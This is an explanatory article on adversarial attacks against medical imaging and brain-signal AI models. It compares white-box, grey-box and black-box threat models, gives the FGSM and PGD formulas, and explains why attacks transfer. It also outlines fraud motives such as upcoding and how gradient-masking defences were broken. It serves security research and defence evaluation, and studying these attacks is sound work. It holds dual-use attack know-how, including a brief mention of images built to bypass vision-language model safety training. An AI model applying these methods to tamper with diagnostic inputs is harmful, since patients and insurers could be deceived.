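# Black-Box and White-Box Attacks on Medical and Biosignal AI: How Much Knowledge of Model Weights Matters

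## What an attacker can know about a medical or brain-signal model

An adversarial attack on a medical AI system is a small, deliberate change to a scan, a heart trace or a brain recording that makes a machine-learning model give the wrong output. An altered chest X-ray would look unchanged to a radiologist, but the model's output would switch from "healthy" to "diseased". Two research groups independently published an effective method for producing such changes in 2013, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025). Other researchers then applied the idea to retinal photographs, X-rays and skin images. *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) extended it to the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, as used in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which turn brain signals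 into commands or assessments. An attack on a BCI could make a wheelchair malfunction, or lead doctors to misjudge whether an unresponsive patient is aware.

How well an attack works depends partly on what the attacker knows. A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and the model under attack is called the target model. A neural network's weights, the numbers learned in training, determine how it responds to every input. An attacker who has a copy of the target model's weights can directly calculate a damaging change to an input, while one who doesn't has to use trial and error or practise on another model. Researchers disagree about which of these attackers a medical system should be able to withstand.

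### From the sensor to the decision

A CT or MRI scanner turns physical measurements into images and sends them over the hospital network to an archive. *Security of Medical Cyber-physical Systems* (2019) describes a typical arrangement in which doctors' workstations fetch the images from that archive and the scanner also connects to its manufacturer's servers for updates and remote control. According to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, routing software uses the standard formats for medical images and records to select the right images and send them to an AI tool. The tool may run on the hospital's own computers or as a cloud service, and the hospital's systems pass its results on to staff.

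An attacker could alter the image at several points. *Know Your Enemy* (2018), a survey of attacks on imaging devices, includes tampering with the signals a CT scanner uses to construct images. In *CT-GAN* (2019), researchers scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the data between the scanner and the archive. Later points of attack include the archive, the link to the AI tool and the doctor's workstation. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* warns that cloud services and automated data exchange may expose more of the system to attack. The point of attack also affects who might notice. The radiologist and the model both receive an image altered before it is archived, but only the model receives one altered between the archive and the AI tool, so the doctor has a clean image next to a wrong result.

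An EEG takes a shorter path, which Zhang and Wu divide into signal acquisition, preprocessing, machine learning and control action. Electrodes pick up the signal, and preprocessing removes frequencies outside the band of interest and rescales the rest. The model then assigns each short stretch of signal, called an epoch, to a class such as "imagined movement of the left hand", and the controller turns that class into a command.

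Zhang and Wu place their attacker between preprocessing and machine learning. They consider this realistic because many BCIs send preprocessed signals to a computer, a phone or the cloud. This position also helps the attacker, because the change reaches the model exactly as designed. A disturbance introduced at the electrodes would first have to pass through filters that could weaken or remove it. Heart traces (electrocardiograms, ECGs) from watches and patches are sent in a similar way, and *Developing medical devices with emerging technologies* lists alteration of data between sensors, gateways and clinical systems among the risks of connected devices.

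### Adversarial examples and how attackers compute them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misread it. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, distinguish this from adding signs of disease to a scan or removing them, which changes what the image shows and can mislead a human reader too. Adversarial examples leave the medical content unchanged. They also target a model that has already been trained, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data.

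The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any single pixel or signal sample. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every position i. The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the data. In a well-known early demonstration, an ε of 0.007 corresponded to the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image. Current benchmarks on photographs often allow 16 of 255 brightness levels. Zhang and Wu used 0.1 or 0.05 on rescaled EEG, where the perturbation had roughly a hundredth of the signal's power, or less.

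Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack only when it gives the particular answer the attacker wants. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) give an example with three classes, A, B and C, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*. An untargeted attack on an input from class A succeeds if the model answers B or C. A targeted attack might force the answer A whatever the true class. With only two classes, such as "disease" and "no disease", each input has only one possible wrong answer, so the distinction disappears.

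The standard method of computing an adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. During training, a loss function L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and the training procedure adjusts the weights θ to make L smaller. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to make L larger. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, lists for each pixel or sample how the loss responds to a small increase there. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every input by the full budget in the harmful direction:

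$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where y is the correct answer. The whole attack takes one gradient calculation.

Because the gradient changes as the input moves, many small steps usually do more damage than one large one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents this iterated form as projected gradient descent (PGD):

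$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, t is the step number, and Π is a projection that moves any value beyond the budget back to the budget's limit.

Both formulas contain θ, so the attacker needs the weights or a substitute for them. They also contain the true label y, which can be a problem in practice because somebody interfering with a BCI does not know what the user intended. Zhang and Wu replace y with the model's own prediction, which usually matches y if the model is usually right.

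### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Studies of these attacks commonly consider five kinds of information an attacker might have about a model. The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. The weights are the network's learned numerical values. EEGNet, a compact network for brain signals, has about a thousand of them, while an image model often has many millions. The training data are the labelled examples from which the model learned. Output scores are the degrees of confidence that the model returns for its classes, for instance "pneumonia, 0.83". Output labels are the predicted classes without scores, for instance "pneumonia".

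In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of the design, such as the training data, but lacks the weights. A black-box attacker also lacks the weights, and their options depend heavily on whether they can query the target, meaning submit inputs and observe the outputs. An attacker who can do this can correct a failed attempt. Otherwise, they have to prepare the altered input on a surrogate model, a stand-in they control, and hope that it also misleads the target.

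In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that they rest on widely varying assumptions. They sort the attacks by whether the attacker can query the model, how much information each query returns, and the quality and quantity of the data the attacker starts with. Their clearest case of unlimited querying is a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, inside a sealed enclave that hides the weights. A purchased BCI headset with a locked model would come close. At the other extreme, the attacker can reach the model only through an unwitting victim and gets no feedback. An outsider attacking an AI tool that only hospital staff can operate is in much the same position.

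An attacker's knowledge also depends on what the model returns for each query. NIST distinguishes score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence values, from decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Published definitions of the three "boxes" do not line up:

| Source | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
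|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu | Has architecture and weights | Has the training data, but neither architecture nor weights | Has none of these, but observes outputs |
| NIST | Has full knowledge, including training data | Anything in between, such as architecture without weights, or weights without training data | Has minimal or no knowledge; may have queries |
| Demontis and colleagues | Has training data, input features, learning algorithm and weights | Not used | Knows the input features only; has no queries |

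The last row comes from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. An attacker who has stolen the weights but never saw the training data is white-box in Zhang and Wu's table and grey-box in NIST's. Someone who buys a BCI and records its outputs is Zhang and Wu's typical black-box attacker, but doesn't fit the definition used by Demontis and colleagues, whose black-box attacker cannot query the model. Wu and colleagues describe the attacker who can observe outputs as the most realistic, while Demontis and colleagues say this of the attacker who cannot query.

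The confusion affects how to interpret results on scans. Bortsova and colleagues report that all earlier black-box studies in medical imaging trained the surrogate on the same data as the target. Those attacks were grey-box by Zhang and Wu's table, and their results probably overstate what an attacker without the hospital's data could do.

### What the weights are worth: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real systems. A model multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "abnormal" if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.1. Changing a single input by that amount moves the total by only 0.001.

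An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative ones. The small effects then add up, and the score rises by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.0. If the attacker instead chooses each direction at random, the effects mostly cancel. The score typically moves by √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03, and is as likely to fall as to rise.

If the attacker has a surrogate whose weights match the target's in 70% of their signs, 700 inputs push the score in the intended direction and 300 push it back. The score therefore moves by 400 × 0.001 = 0.4, more than ten times as far as it would by chance. An attack designed on one model can therefore work on another that differs from it in many details.

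Suppose a recording starts with a score of 0.3 and the attacker wants it below zero. At ε = 0.1, the white-box attack and the surrogate attack both succeed, so counting only successes would show no advantage to having the weights. At ε = 0.05, the white-box attack lowers the score by 0.5 and succeeds, while the surrogate attack lowers it by 0.2 and fails. The measured advantage of having the weights depends on the perturbation budget ε that the experimenter picks, and a large budget can hide it.

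An attacker can also get this knowledge by querying the model. If the model returns a score, the attacker can change one input value slightly at a time and see whether the score rises or falls, so 1,000 queries reveal the direction of the effect for 1,000 values. Practical methods need fewer queries. If the model returns only a label, most small changes don't affect it. Suya and colleagues explain that attackers then usually start from a reference input that the model already classifies as they want, and reduce its difference from the original.

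Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if a linear model has n inputs and an average weight size of m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. The effect grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than ε. The effect of random noise grows only with √n, so when the weights are equal in size, knowing their signs makes the attack √n times stronger. One epoch in one of Zhang and Wu's datasets has 32 channels of 256 samples, or 8,192 inputs, which would make the factor about 90. Random noise of the same size as Zhang and Wu's attacks barely changed their models' accuracy.

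### Why attacks transfer

Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to mislead another. Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation. They argued that neural networks behave in a largely linear way, much like the toy model above, and that networks that learn the same task end up with effectively similar weights and therefore similar weak directions.

The linear part of this explanation has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where networks stop being linear along a given line. The original input and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions, and the path between them was more non-linear than a path in a random direction. The formula still works on real networks, so the linear picture is a useful approximation to the attack even if it doesn't explain why adversarial examples exist.

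Demontis and colleagues use the approximation more cautiously, to work out what transfer should depend on. For a small change whose overall length is at most ε, the increase in the target's loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \cdot R \cdot S$$

where S is the size of the target's gradient and R is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. R is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A white-box attacker has R = 1, which gives the upper limit. In the toy example R is 0.4 if the surrogate's weights are also of equal size, and 0.4 is the share of the full effect that the surrogate achieved.

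They add a third quantity, which is how much the surrogate's loss varies when it is retrained on a fresh sample of similar data. If the loss surface changes a lot from one training run to the next, an attack fitted to one version is unlikely to work on a different model.

To test this, the group trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten digits and sent no queries to the targets. Gradient alignment predicted how similar the surrogate attack and the white-box attack would be, and how much of the damage carried over to the target. Attacks built on simpler surrogates, which learn smoother functions, transferred better on average. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. Further experiments on Android malware confirmed the main findings.

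These were small classifiers on two-class problems, very different from a hospital imaging model. An attacker without the weights cannot compute R, because it requires the target's gradient, and gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. White-box attacks also do not set a firm upper limit on damage. In the group's poisoning experiments, some surrogate attacks did more damage than the white-box attack, and the group cites an earlier report of the same result for adversarial examples. A search on a smooth surrogate can find a more damaging attack than a search on the target's own rugged loss surface. A weak white-box attack may therefore reflect a poor search, so it does not guarantee that the model is safe.

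An older objection to explaining transfer by similarity is that transfer is not symmetric. Zhang and Wu mention work which found that attacks may transfer much better from model A to model B than from B to A, whereas similarity should be the same in both directions. Demontis and colleagues' formula can account for this because R is the same in both directions but S depends only on the target. Figures from Goodfellow and colleagues fit this pattern. They compared an ordinary network with one given adversarial training, in which the developer adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training set. Attacks from the ordinary network caused an error rate of 19.6% on the adversarially trained one, and attacks in the opposite direction caused an error rate of 40.9%.

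The formula does not account for an attack becoming too closely fitted to its surrogate. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under uniform conditions on 1,000 photographs. They designed most of the attacks on ResNet-50, a common image network, and then tried them on other models. Iterated FGSM fooled ResNet-50 in 99.6% of cases, compared with 49.2% for one-step FGSM, but it transferred less well. On VGG-16, another network of the same broad type, the iterated attack succeeded in 36.5% of cases and the one-step attack in 54.6%. On a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, the rates were 7.5% and 11.9%.

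Much of the later research has aimed to prevent this overfitting, for instance by averaging gradients over several steps or over altered copies of the image, or by retraining the surrogate. One retraining method raised the success rate against the same vision transformer to 75.3%. A low transfer rate from an old or basic attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from people who lack its weights.

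Targeted attacks transfer less easily than untargeted ones, because the surrogate must reach one particular answer in the same way as the target model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one targeted method succeeded every time on ResNet-50, 6.2% of the time on VGG-16 and under 1% of the time on the vision transformer. The best targeted methods reached 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on the vision transformer, still below the best untargeted attacks.

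Other researchers try to explain why attacks transfer between models by studying what the models learn internally. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) starts from the idea that networks pack more features into their internal space than it has dimensions, so features overlap and changing one disturbs others. The paper proves that two models have identical best attack directions if their feature arrangements differ only by a rotation. In its experiments, transfer fell from 98% to 33% to 5% as the arrangements became less alike.

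Adversarial training seems to make models sensitive to more similar regions of an image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found almost no similarity in sensitive regions between ordinary classifiers but consistent similarity between hardened ones, and attacks also transferred better between the hardened ones. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes this to hardened models' reliance on meaningful parts of the image, which other models also use. An attacker can therefore exploit this defence by choosing a hardened model as the surrogate.

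No single factor explains every case of transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared network design mattered more under one attack method, while shared pre-training and data mattered more under another. It did not measure gradients directly, so the mechanism remains an inference. Transfer also sometimes fails outright. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) cites work in which images built to override the safety training of one vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, did not transfer to other such models despite considerable effort. For now, finding out whether an attack will transfer to a given medical model requires testing each pair of source and target models.

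### How experiments score an attack

Many studies report accuracy before and after the attack, but raw accuracy can mislead when one class is much more common than the others. In one of Zhang and Wu's datasets, a screen flashes six images and the model has to detect the brain's response to the one the user has in mind. A model that always answered "no" would be right about 83% of the time without ever detecting that response. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each class, would give that model 50%. Chance level is 50% for two classes and 25% for the four imagined movements in another of their datasets. An attack can push accuracy well below chance because it steers the model toward wrong answers, whereas noise would only make the right answer harder to detect.

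Studies of diagnostic models often report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, healthy patients tend to score higher than sick ones. AUC does not depend on the score threshold a clinic uses for treatment. An attack that raised every patient's score by the same amount would leave AUC unchanged, even if it put every healthy patient above that threshold.

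## The view that the attacker without the weights matters most

Many researchers think medical models should be judged mainly against attackers who have never had the weights. Bortsova and colleagues consider black-box attacks "the most realistic scenario" for medical image analysis, and Zhang and Wu call the black-box case the "most practical scenario" for BCIs. Jiang, Zhang and Wu's *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2019) describes the white-box setting as "impractical in many real-world applications". NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces a system offers for normal use. The same judgement appears in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) and *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025).

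These researchers assume different attackers. Bortsova and colleagues' attacker cannot query the target model. Zhang and Wu's attacker buys a commercial BCI and trains a surrogate model on their own brain signals and the device's responses. To simulate this, Zhang and Wu split the volunteers in each of three datasets into two groups. The larger group, of 7 to 14 people, supplied the data for the target model, and the other one or two people supplied the attacker's recordings.

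Papers often conflate two arguments for this view. The first is that few people have the weights of a commercial model, and the second is that many people could attack the model without them.

### The likelihood argument

Koga and Takemoto (2021) write in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* that developers generally deploy medical image classifiers as closed-source software or behind interfaces that accept an input and return an output. Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* that companies sell access to their models and hide the weights to protect their intellectual property.

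Even academic researchers seldom release weights. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* found that 13 of 113 deep-learning studies (11.5%) in leading radiology journals had shared their models. For traditional regression models, which authors can publish as a short list of coefficients, the figure was 73.3%. One of the journals, *Radiology*, requires authors to disclose their code. Fourteen of its 21 deep-learning studies did so, but only two shared the trained model, so an attacker would usually have at most grey-box access, meaning the code without the weights.

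Manufacturers often disclose little about training data either. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed 691 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found no reported training sample size for more than half. This is only indirect evidence that the data are private, since a company could train on a public dataset without mentioning it.

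Some medical models, however, have public weights. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) praises the developers of two eye-imaging models, RETFound and RETFound Green, for publishing the weights so that others could adapt them. A hospital that builds on either model starts from weights anyone can download, although further training changes them. The architecture is also often easy to guess. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2019), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues observed that nearly all the most successful published methods adapted one of a few standard image networks. They also expected most architectures to become public through peer review. The argument that attackers are unlikely to have inside knowledge of a model is therefore stronger for its weights than for the rest of its design.

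### The reach argument

If an attack works without the weights, anyone who can alter an input is a potential attacker, and hiding the weights doesn't stop them. Finlayson and colleagues stress that adversarial examples let people who submit data influence a model without access to the model or the computers that run it.

Koga and Takemoto tested whether an attacker who sees only a model's output scores could find a universal perturbation, a single change that misleads the model on most inputs. Their method starts with no change and repeatedly tries adding or subtracting a random smooth pattern. It keeps the pattern if the model's confidence in its original answers falls across a set of images. On skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays, the resulting perturbations generally succeeded 40% to 90% of the time. On the X-rays, the perturbation made the model classify almost every image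 as pneumonia. This changed only about half of its answers because half of the images already showed pneumonia.

The procedure is simple but needs many queries. For the X-rays, Koga and Takemoto used 200 images and allowed up to 5,000 rounds. Each round requires at least one new score for every image, so a full run would take at least a million queries. An attacker with a copy of the software could manage that, but a radiographer sending images through a hospital's system probably could not. The attacker needs to do this only once, though, because the finished perturbation also works on new images.

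Finlayson and colleagues' experiments are often cited for the same point. Their attacker used a separately trained surrogate, and the target's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 0.01% on retinal photographs and from 87.6% to 37.9% on skin images. They call this a black-box attack, but the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. The result therefore applies to an attacker who knows or correctly guesses the target's architecture.

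The newest version of the argument concerns pre-trained encoders, which are models trained on broad data that others reuse as the base of their own systems. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) designed attacks on public EEG encoders and found that the attacks also misled private models built from those encoders, without querying those models. They conclude that keeping the private model's weights secret does not necessarily prevent such attacks.

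### How the two arguments fit together

The likelihood argument depends on secrecy keeping the weights from most people, so a developer who accepts it has a reason to guard them closely. If the reach argument is right, secrecy gives little protection, and a developer would put more effort into other defences.

Neither argument is enough on its own. If attacks without the weights hardly ever worked, the most common attacker would pose little threat, and the rare attacker with the weights would be the main danger. It would matter little which attacker a developer tested against if attacks without the weights worked as well as white-box attacks.

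A rough calculation combines the two. The expected number of successful attackers in a group is

$$N \times m \times s$$

where N is the number of people able to try, m is the share willing to, and s is their chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people have a model's weights and 200 others can alter its inputs. One in a hundred of each group is willing to cheat, and the attack works 95% of the time with the weights and 30% without. The first group then yields 0.019 expected successes and the second 0.6, about thirty times as many. The success rate without the weights would have to fall below 1% before the first group became the larger threat.

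The result depends heavily on m. If both people with the weights were determined to cheat, they would be the larger threat. So it matters who would want to attack, and whether those people tend to have the weights.

### Who might attack, and why

Finlayson and colleagues describe the motives for an attack in most detail. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and they cite an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. Insurers pay according to codes that record each diagnosis and treatment, and some providers "upcode", choosing the codes that bring the highest payments. Finlayson and colleagues expect insurers to respond by requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses before they pay. A provider who could control the algorithm's output could then control the payment.

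Their main example is based on a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required a model's output to support the need for surgery, a doctor like this could perturb the skin images until it did. Choosing borderline cases, on which specialists disagree anyway, would make the fraud very hard for a human reviewer to detect.

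Drug companies might want to bias clinical trials. Trials of cancer drugs often measure tumours on chest scans, and if regulators one day required a model to do the measuring, a company could alter the scans so that its drug appeared to work. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study that put the median revenue from a cancer drug at up to $1.67 billion four years after approval. Providers could also use false positives on chest X-rays to justify biopsies, further scans or surgery. Bortsova and colleagues list needless referrals and prescriptions among the possible harms. Insurers have the opposite incentive, and might perturb images of mild diabetic eye disease so that fewer patients qualified for surgery.

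A simpler fraud would be to submit another patient's scan. Finlayson and colleagues point out that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can identify a person almost as a fingerprint does, so software could detect the swap by comparing each image with the patient's earlier ones. An adversarial example would pass this check because it leaves the identifying features intact.

These scenarios are hypothetical, and most depend on insurers or regulators handing decisions to algorithms. The fraud figures are for ordinary fraud, so they show that the motive exists but not that anyone would choose this method. The motive for attacking BCIs is less clear. Zhang and Wu describe how an attacker could drive a wheelchair user into danger, but not who would gain from it.

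### Whether insiders also lack the weights

Many of these suspects are insiders. Bortsova and colleagues make the same point about financial fraud, where the attacker would already be inside the healthcare system. But access to a hospital's systems is different from access to the files of the company that built the model.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI*, a survey of attacks and defences, sort possible attackers by role:

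| Possible attacker | Possible motive | Likely access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Hiding a stigmatised condition, or moving up a surgery waiting list | Usually none, but may supply some of the data |
| Healthcare practitioner | Billing for unnecessary or fictitious treatment | Can send queries and control inputs, usually without the weights |
| Company providing the AI service | Curiosity about private data, or joint fraud with a practitioner | May have the weights |
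| Insurer or other outside organisation | Changing what it pays or earns | Limited, so likely to work with others |
| Cybercriminal | Ransom, disruption or data theft | Usually no direct control, but may exploit weak hospital systems |

By this account, the typical dishonest clinician fits the view well, since they can alter images and see the results but do not have the weights. They may also have thousands of labelled scans from their own hospital to train a surrogate on. How much those scans help depends partly on where the target's training data came from, since Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks weaken when the surrogate and the target are trained on different data.

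Some insiders do have the weights. Finlayson and colleagues expect hospitals to rely heavily on physician-researchers to develop imaging models, and a hospital that trains its own model has its weights. An insurer that commissions a model to check claims could presumably require access to the weights in the contract. Fraud can also involve several people, only one of whom needs the weights. Chang and colleagues cite a US enforcement action against 193 defendants, including 76 doctors and other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses.

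Chang and colleagues assumed such a conspiracy in their experiment on adversarial examples, in which a dishonest AI provider with full access to the model might help practitioners make healthy patients appear ill. They attacked BiomedCLIP, a model trained on 15 million pairs of biomedical images and text, using 100 images that it had classified correctly. Changes of at most 8 of 255 brightness levels reduced its accuracy on these images to 5%. The experiment shows that an attacker with the weights can easily mislead the model, but it did not test fraudulent diagnosis, because the model's task was to recognise the type of image, such as a brain MRI or a chest X-ray.

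### Which threats researchers have studied

Chang and colleagues collected 101 papers on the security and privacy of healthcare AI from the previous ten years. Of these, 43.8% concerned adversarial examples and 8.2% concerned attacks that make a model unusable or unreliable for everyone. Image-based diagnosis accounted for 41.1% of the research and predicting disease risk for only 2%. They found no attacks on AI for surgical guidance or surgical robots, and suggested that both attackers and researchers may have trouble getting access to such systems.

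These percentages measure what researchers study, which depends partly on what they can obtain. Chang and colleagues say that research is largely confined to public datasets and controlled experiments because health data are mostly private and ethical rules limit tests on working systems. This particularly affects the evidence for the reach argument, because training the attacker's model and the target on the same data can make transfer look easier than it would be for an outsider.

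Researchers do not always study the kind of attacker they call realistic. *LatAtk*, a paper on attacks that transfer between medical imaging models, calls full knowledge of the target a "prevalent assumption" in the field. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a company testing its own closed product may want to focus on the most likely attacks, which could mean leaving out attackers with complete knowledge.

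### What would count against the view

The likelihood argument would be weaker if evidence showed that motivated attackers can often get the weights, whether from a public release, a theft or a colluding supplier. Raj and colleagues show that an attacker without the weights can still get a close surrogate by querying a private imaging model and training a working imitation of it. A single leak could also suddenly make the weights available to everyone, and hospitals might then be slow to replace the model. To show how slowly hospitals update software, Finlayson and colleagues note that in 2013 most US hospitals still used a disease-coding system published in 1978.

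The reach argument would fail if attacks lost most of their effect when the surrogate differed from the target in data and design, as a real outsider's would. It would be weaker if attacks needed more queries than a hospital system allows, or changes large enough for staff to notice. Bortsova and colleagues' results give some support to the last objection. In their black-box tests, the changes became visible before the attacks reached full strength, and they concede that medical imaging systems "may not be very easy to attack" in this setting.

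Both arguments also assume that the attacker can alter the input. If few people can do that, the number of potential attackers is small whether or not they need the weights.

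## The view that safety should be judged against an attacker who has the weights

Researchers in machine-learning security usually test a model against an attacker who knows everything about it, even if few real attackers would. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains why, after other researchers had quickly broken most published defences, and advises anyone who proposes a defence to assume that attackers know exactly how it works. According to NIST, researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against "worst-case adversaries" and to evaluate protective measures.

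### Why a failed attack proves little

For a given model, input and perturbation budget, a damaging change either exists or doesn't. The attacker's knowledge affects only how easily they can find it. Let a* be the model's accuracy when every input has received the worst change the budget allows. Calculating a* exactly is usually impractical, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model. A real attack misses some of the damaging changes, so the accuracy it leaves is never below a*:

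$$a^* \le a_{\text{white}} \le a_{\text{black}}$$

The second inequality holds if both attackers search as well as they can, because an attacker with the weights can always ignore them and use a black-box method. A model that withstands every white-box attack therefore withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse doesn't follow.

The gap between the black-box result and a* depends on how good the attack is. In Wang and colleagues' tests, newer transfer attacks did far better than older ones against the same vision transformer, so a developer who had run only an older attack would have thought the model fairly safe.

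Query-based attacks have a similar problem. According to Carlini and colleagues in 2019, it was not unusual for a black-box attack to need more than 100,000 queries. A test that stopped at 10,000 could therefore pass a model that the same attack would have broken with more queries. Newer methods need far fewer, so an old black-box result can become too optimistic even if the model has not changed.

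Carlini and colleagues also consider worst-case tests useful when nobody is attacking the system. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. If a determined attacker cannot make the system fail, random noise is unlikely to do so either. This argument applies only when the attack fails. A successful attack on an EEG model is little evidence of how often a loose electrode would cause the same error, and random noise barely affected Zhang and Wu's models.

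The minimum test that security researchers ask for is weaker than a full white-box test. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue that any compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries, but they allow the defender to keep the weights secret. This grey-box attacker is still much stronger than the one in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, who cannot query the target.

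### Defences that hid the gradient

The best-known evidence for this view comes from defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. By then, researchers routinely tested defences with attacks that follow the gradient over many steps, such as PGD, and several new defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and attacked each defence under the threat model its developers had chosen.

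Seven of the nine defences relied, in several ways, on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The damaging changes still existed, but the gradient no longer pointed towards them, so standard attacks failed to find them.

Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually changes none of the digits, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Combined with adversarial training, the method had a reported accuracy of 80% on small photographs against an attacker with the weights, at ε = 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples transferred from another model cut the accuracy to 67%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker without the weights had done more damage than one who had them.

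Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding when they computed the model's answer, but replaced its steps with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. This gradient was approximate, but following it over many steps reduced accuracy to 30%. A model adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47% accuracy under the same budget. The encoded model did worse because it had been trained against a weaker attack.

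Another defence resized each image by a random amount and added a border of random width before classifying it. An attack fitted to one size and border often failed on the next. The developers tested an attack that covered a small set of these combinations and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random combinations at each step, which produced image changes that worked whatever size and border were used.

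PixelDefend used a generative model to make each image more typical before classification. Gradients calculated through this long procedure tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control, as they do in an extremely deep network, so Athalye and colleagues again substituted a simpler function when computing them.

| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
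|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Stepped inputs | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding or compressing the image | Non-smooth and sometimes random processing | Over 60% for the strongest versions | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A very long calculation | 46% | 9% |

The defences were tested on different images and with different perturbation budgets, so the rows can't be ranked. Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven defences that hid the gradient and partly broke the other. The two defences that did not hide the gradient both used forms of adversarial training, and their developers' claims held up.

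All seven defences had seemed strong when developers with access to the weights tested them. Access was therefore not enough, and the attack also had to be adapted to the defence. For this reason Carlini and colleagues emphasise adaptive attacks most, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. They also recommend running black-box attacks to check the white-box result. The white-box attack is probably faulty if a black-box attack does better, if a one-step attack beats an iterated one, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit.

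These experiments used ordinary photographs and handwritten digits, so the exact figures would not carry over to a scan or a heart trace. But the same testing errors could occur with any kind of input, including in tests of the defences researchers have since proposed for EEG and ECG models.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and its fit with model weights

Carlini and colleagues base their advice on a rule from cryptography. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Designs tend to leak, and users can replace a leaked key much more easily than a leaked design.

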